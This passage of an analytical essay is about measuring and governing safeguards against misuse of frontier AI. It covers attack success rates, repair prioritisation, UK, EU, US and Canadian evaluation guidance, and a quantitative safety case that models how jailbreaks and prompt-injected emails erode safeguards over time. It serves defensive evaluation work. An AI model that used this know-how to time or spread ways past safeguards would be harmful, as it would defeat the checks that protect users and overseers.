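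The designer also needs a list of everything the agent can read, change or send, and an estimate of how much useful work each restriction would prevent. Success rates can help the designer choose between filters, but multiplying them gives the correct combined rate only if the defenses fail independently. Suppose 5% of attacks get past the model and 10% get past a filter. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks get past both. But if the filter misses every attack that gets past the model, 5% get past both, and an adaptive attacker will look for attacks that do.

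### Ordering repairs

Engineers need the exploit to fix a flaw, because they can reproduce the attack and find its cause. An overall success rate of 4% doesn't show them what to fix. To decide what to repair first, they also need to know how many users each flaw affects, whether attackers are using it, how much harm it does, and how long the repair will take.

Repair time can make it better to fix the less harmful flaw first. Suppose flaw A causes 10 units of harm a day and takes 20 days to fix, while flaw B causes 4 units a day and takes two days. If one team fixes A first, the total harm by the time both are fixed is $10 \times 20 + 4 \times 22 = 288$ units. If it fixes B first, the total is $4 \times 2 + 10 \times 22 = 228$. The team should start with the flaw that has the highest ratio of daily harm to repair time, which is B.

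After a report of a single exploit, the likely mistake is to block only that exact attack and consider the problem solved. A success rate is then useful for checking the fix, if it is measured on variants the engineers haven't seen.

### Restricting a product by law

A single exploit also carries more weight than an average attack success rate when a government decides whether to suspend a model, but only if it shows serious harm that attackers couldn't otherwise cause. The government also needs to know how broadly the exploit works and whether a milder measure would be enough. If the existence of a jailbreak were sufficient grounds, officials could ban every chatbot. The public record of the Fable 5 suspension doesn't show how officials weighed these factors.

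A legal limit on attack success rates would also be a mistake. A law that required a rate below 1% without specifying the attackers, the number of attempts and the judge would reward developers for choosing an easy test.

The US government has a different process for cyber capabilities under an executive order of June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that security agencies measure these capabilities with classified benchmarks. The government then asks participating developers for access to any model above a classified threshold, for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". The article criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes adding federally funded research centres as assessors and publishing the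 criteria for trusted partners.

The criticism seems fair, although there are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. The benchmarks also measure what a model can do, so they are evidence about possible harm, not about how easily someone can get past the safeguards.

### What official guidance asks evaluators to disclose

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is the guidance closest to this subject. It sets out five steps. The developer states which attackers and harms the safeguards must stop, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and argues that this is sufficient. An attack success rate alone would supply only part of the third step, the evidence that the safeguards work.

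Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* notes that it calls for red teaming and for reproducible, transparent evaluations that inform decisions about acceptable risk. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that providers must also eventually estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk. A success rate contributes to the likelihood estimate, and an exploit can help establish the severity.

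The code also requires independent external evaluations, but exempts a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Developers can support a claim of similar safety partly with comparable benchmark results. This is a weak point because two models can have the same average score while a serious exploit works on only one of them.

Current US guidance is more detailed about statistics than about attackers. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft for people who run these evaluations and invited comments from procurement specialists and others who read the results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalise beyond their evidence.

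The companion publication described in NIST's *New Report* distinguishes a system's performance on the items in a benchmark from its expected performance on the wider population of similar items. An evaluator should state which of the two an error bar is for. Neither measures how the system performs against the attacks it actually receives.

Two newer US drafts cover topics closer to adversarial risk. On November 9, 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a new edition of their taxonomy, which classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Evaluators could use its terms to state a threat model. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability that a system gives its user. The draft is open for comment until February 22. SI stands for "super intelligence",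 which NIST now uses in place of AI.

*Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026) is joint guidance from nine governments and the EU on automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It tells evaluators to check automated judges against human labels and to record every change they make to a test, but it leaves red teaming and the interpretation of results out of scope.

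In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to disclose a test's purpose, method, system configuration and uncertainty, and to withhold details that could enable misuse. An evaluator who follows this advice might publish the number of attempts and the judge's error rates but not the successful prompts.

### A safety case for safeguards

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as a way to connect such evidence to a decision. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Evidence supports narrow claims, which in turn support a broader one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a safety case for a hypothetical developer. Its main claim is that the developer's assistant doesn't raise the expected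 harm from misuse above a threshold $T$.

The developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member fulfils in a given time. Each answer gets a grade from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. Instead of banning red team members for suspicious requests, the developer adds to their recorded time, based on a separate test of how long it takes to get around a ban.

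The next step is to convert time into risk. Let $a$ be the number of serious misuse attempts a year, $D$ the damage from a successful one, and $f_T(t)$ the distribution of how long people are willing to work on an attempt. The added risk is

$$U = aD\int_0^\infty \big[p_{\text{post}}(t) - p_{\text{none}}(t)\big]\, f_T(t)\,dt,$$

where $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ are the chances of success after time $t$ with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant. The red team's results enter through

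$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Here $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the chance of success with an assistant that has no safeguards, $Q$ is the number of requests a person makes per day, and $E(r)$ is the extra time it takes to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests. With safeguards, a person can get just as far but needs longer.

Suppose a project requires 300 requests at ten a day, and everyone who completes them has a 5% chance of success. Without safeguards, the project takes 30 days, and 70% of people who attempt it will work that long. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, only 20% will finish. With ten attempts a year, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes per year from 0.35 to 0.1. If nobody could succeed without the assistant, the added risk is $0.1D$ per year, which would be acceptable if the threshold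 $T$ were $0.2D$.

Somebody may still find a universal jailbreak after release, so the developer keeps testing and promises to reduce the risk within a month of seeing it approach $T$, restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden failure of all safeguards. The risk took three months to exceed $T$ because the attempts take a long time.

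### Whether the developer notices in time

The response after release is the step most likely to fail. In the example with 300 requests, a jailbreak that people can copy from a forum cuts the extra 60 days to almost nothing and brings the expected number of successes back to 0.35. The red team's advantage in skill over the average novice no longer matters, because a novice can copy the jailbreak without that skill.

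In the simulation, the risk exceeds the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer's response takes one month from when it notices the danger, so it has at most two months to notice. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer pays bounties for jailbreaks, searches the internet for them and buys them on black markets. Real companies may be slower to notice, as xAI's automated reply to Barton-Cooper suggests.

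The more widely a jailbreak spreads, the more people it helps and the easier it is to notice, so one that stays secret helps fewer people than the simulation assumes. This argument is probably weakest for a jailbreak that circulates only among people who want to do harm.

The three-month figure is also uncertain, because it comes from example settings rather than measurements and the simulation assumes that a jailbreak doesn't lead more people to make attempts. If the risk rose linearly from near zero and the number of attempts tripled, the risk would reach the threshold after one month, leaving no time to notice the problem. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because new attempts would take weeks to make progress. But a developer who relied on the three-month figure would need to show that the conclusion still holds when such assumptions change. Clymer and colleagues advise caution when a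 safety case is sensitive to details of the model.

Allowing a month for the response is easier to defend. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and added a new classifier in less than three weeks, though it was acting under a government order. A company deciding for itself whether to withdraw its best product might spend part of the month debating whether the risk was real.

Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harms that take only a few requests, where the developer couldn't respond in time. Prompt injection can cause such harm with a single document. If every hostile document in the company's mail carried the 60% exploit, the company would suffer about 1.8 breaches on average during a month-long repair.
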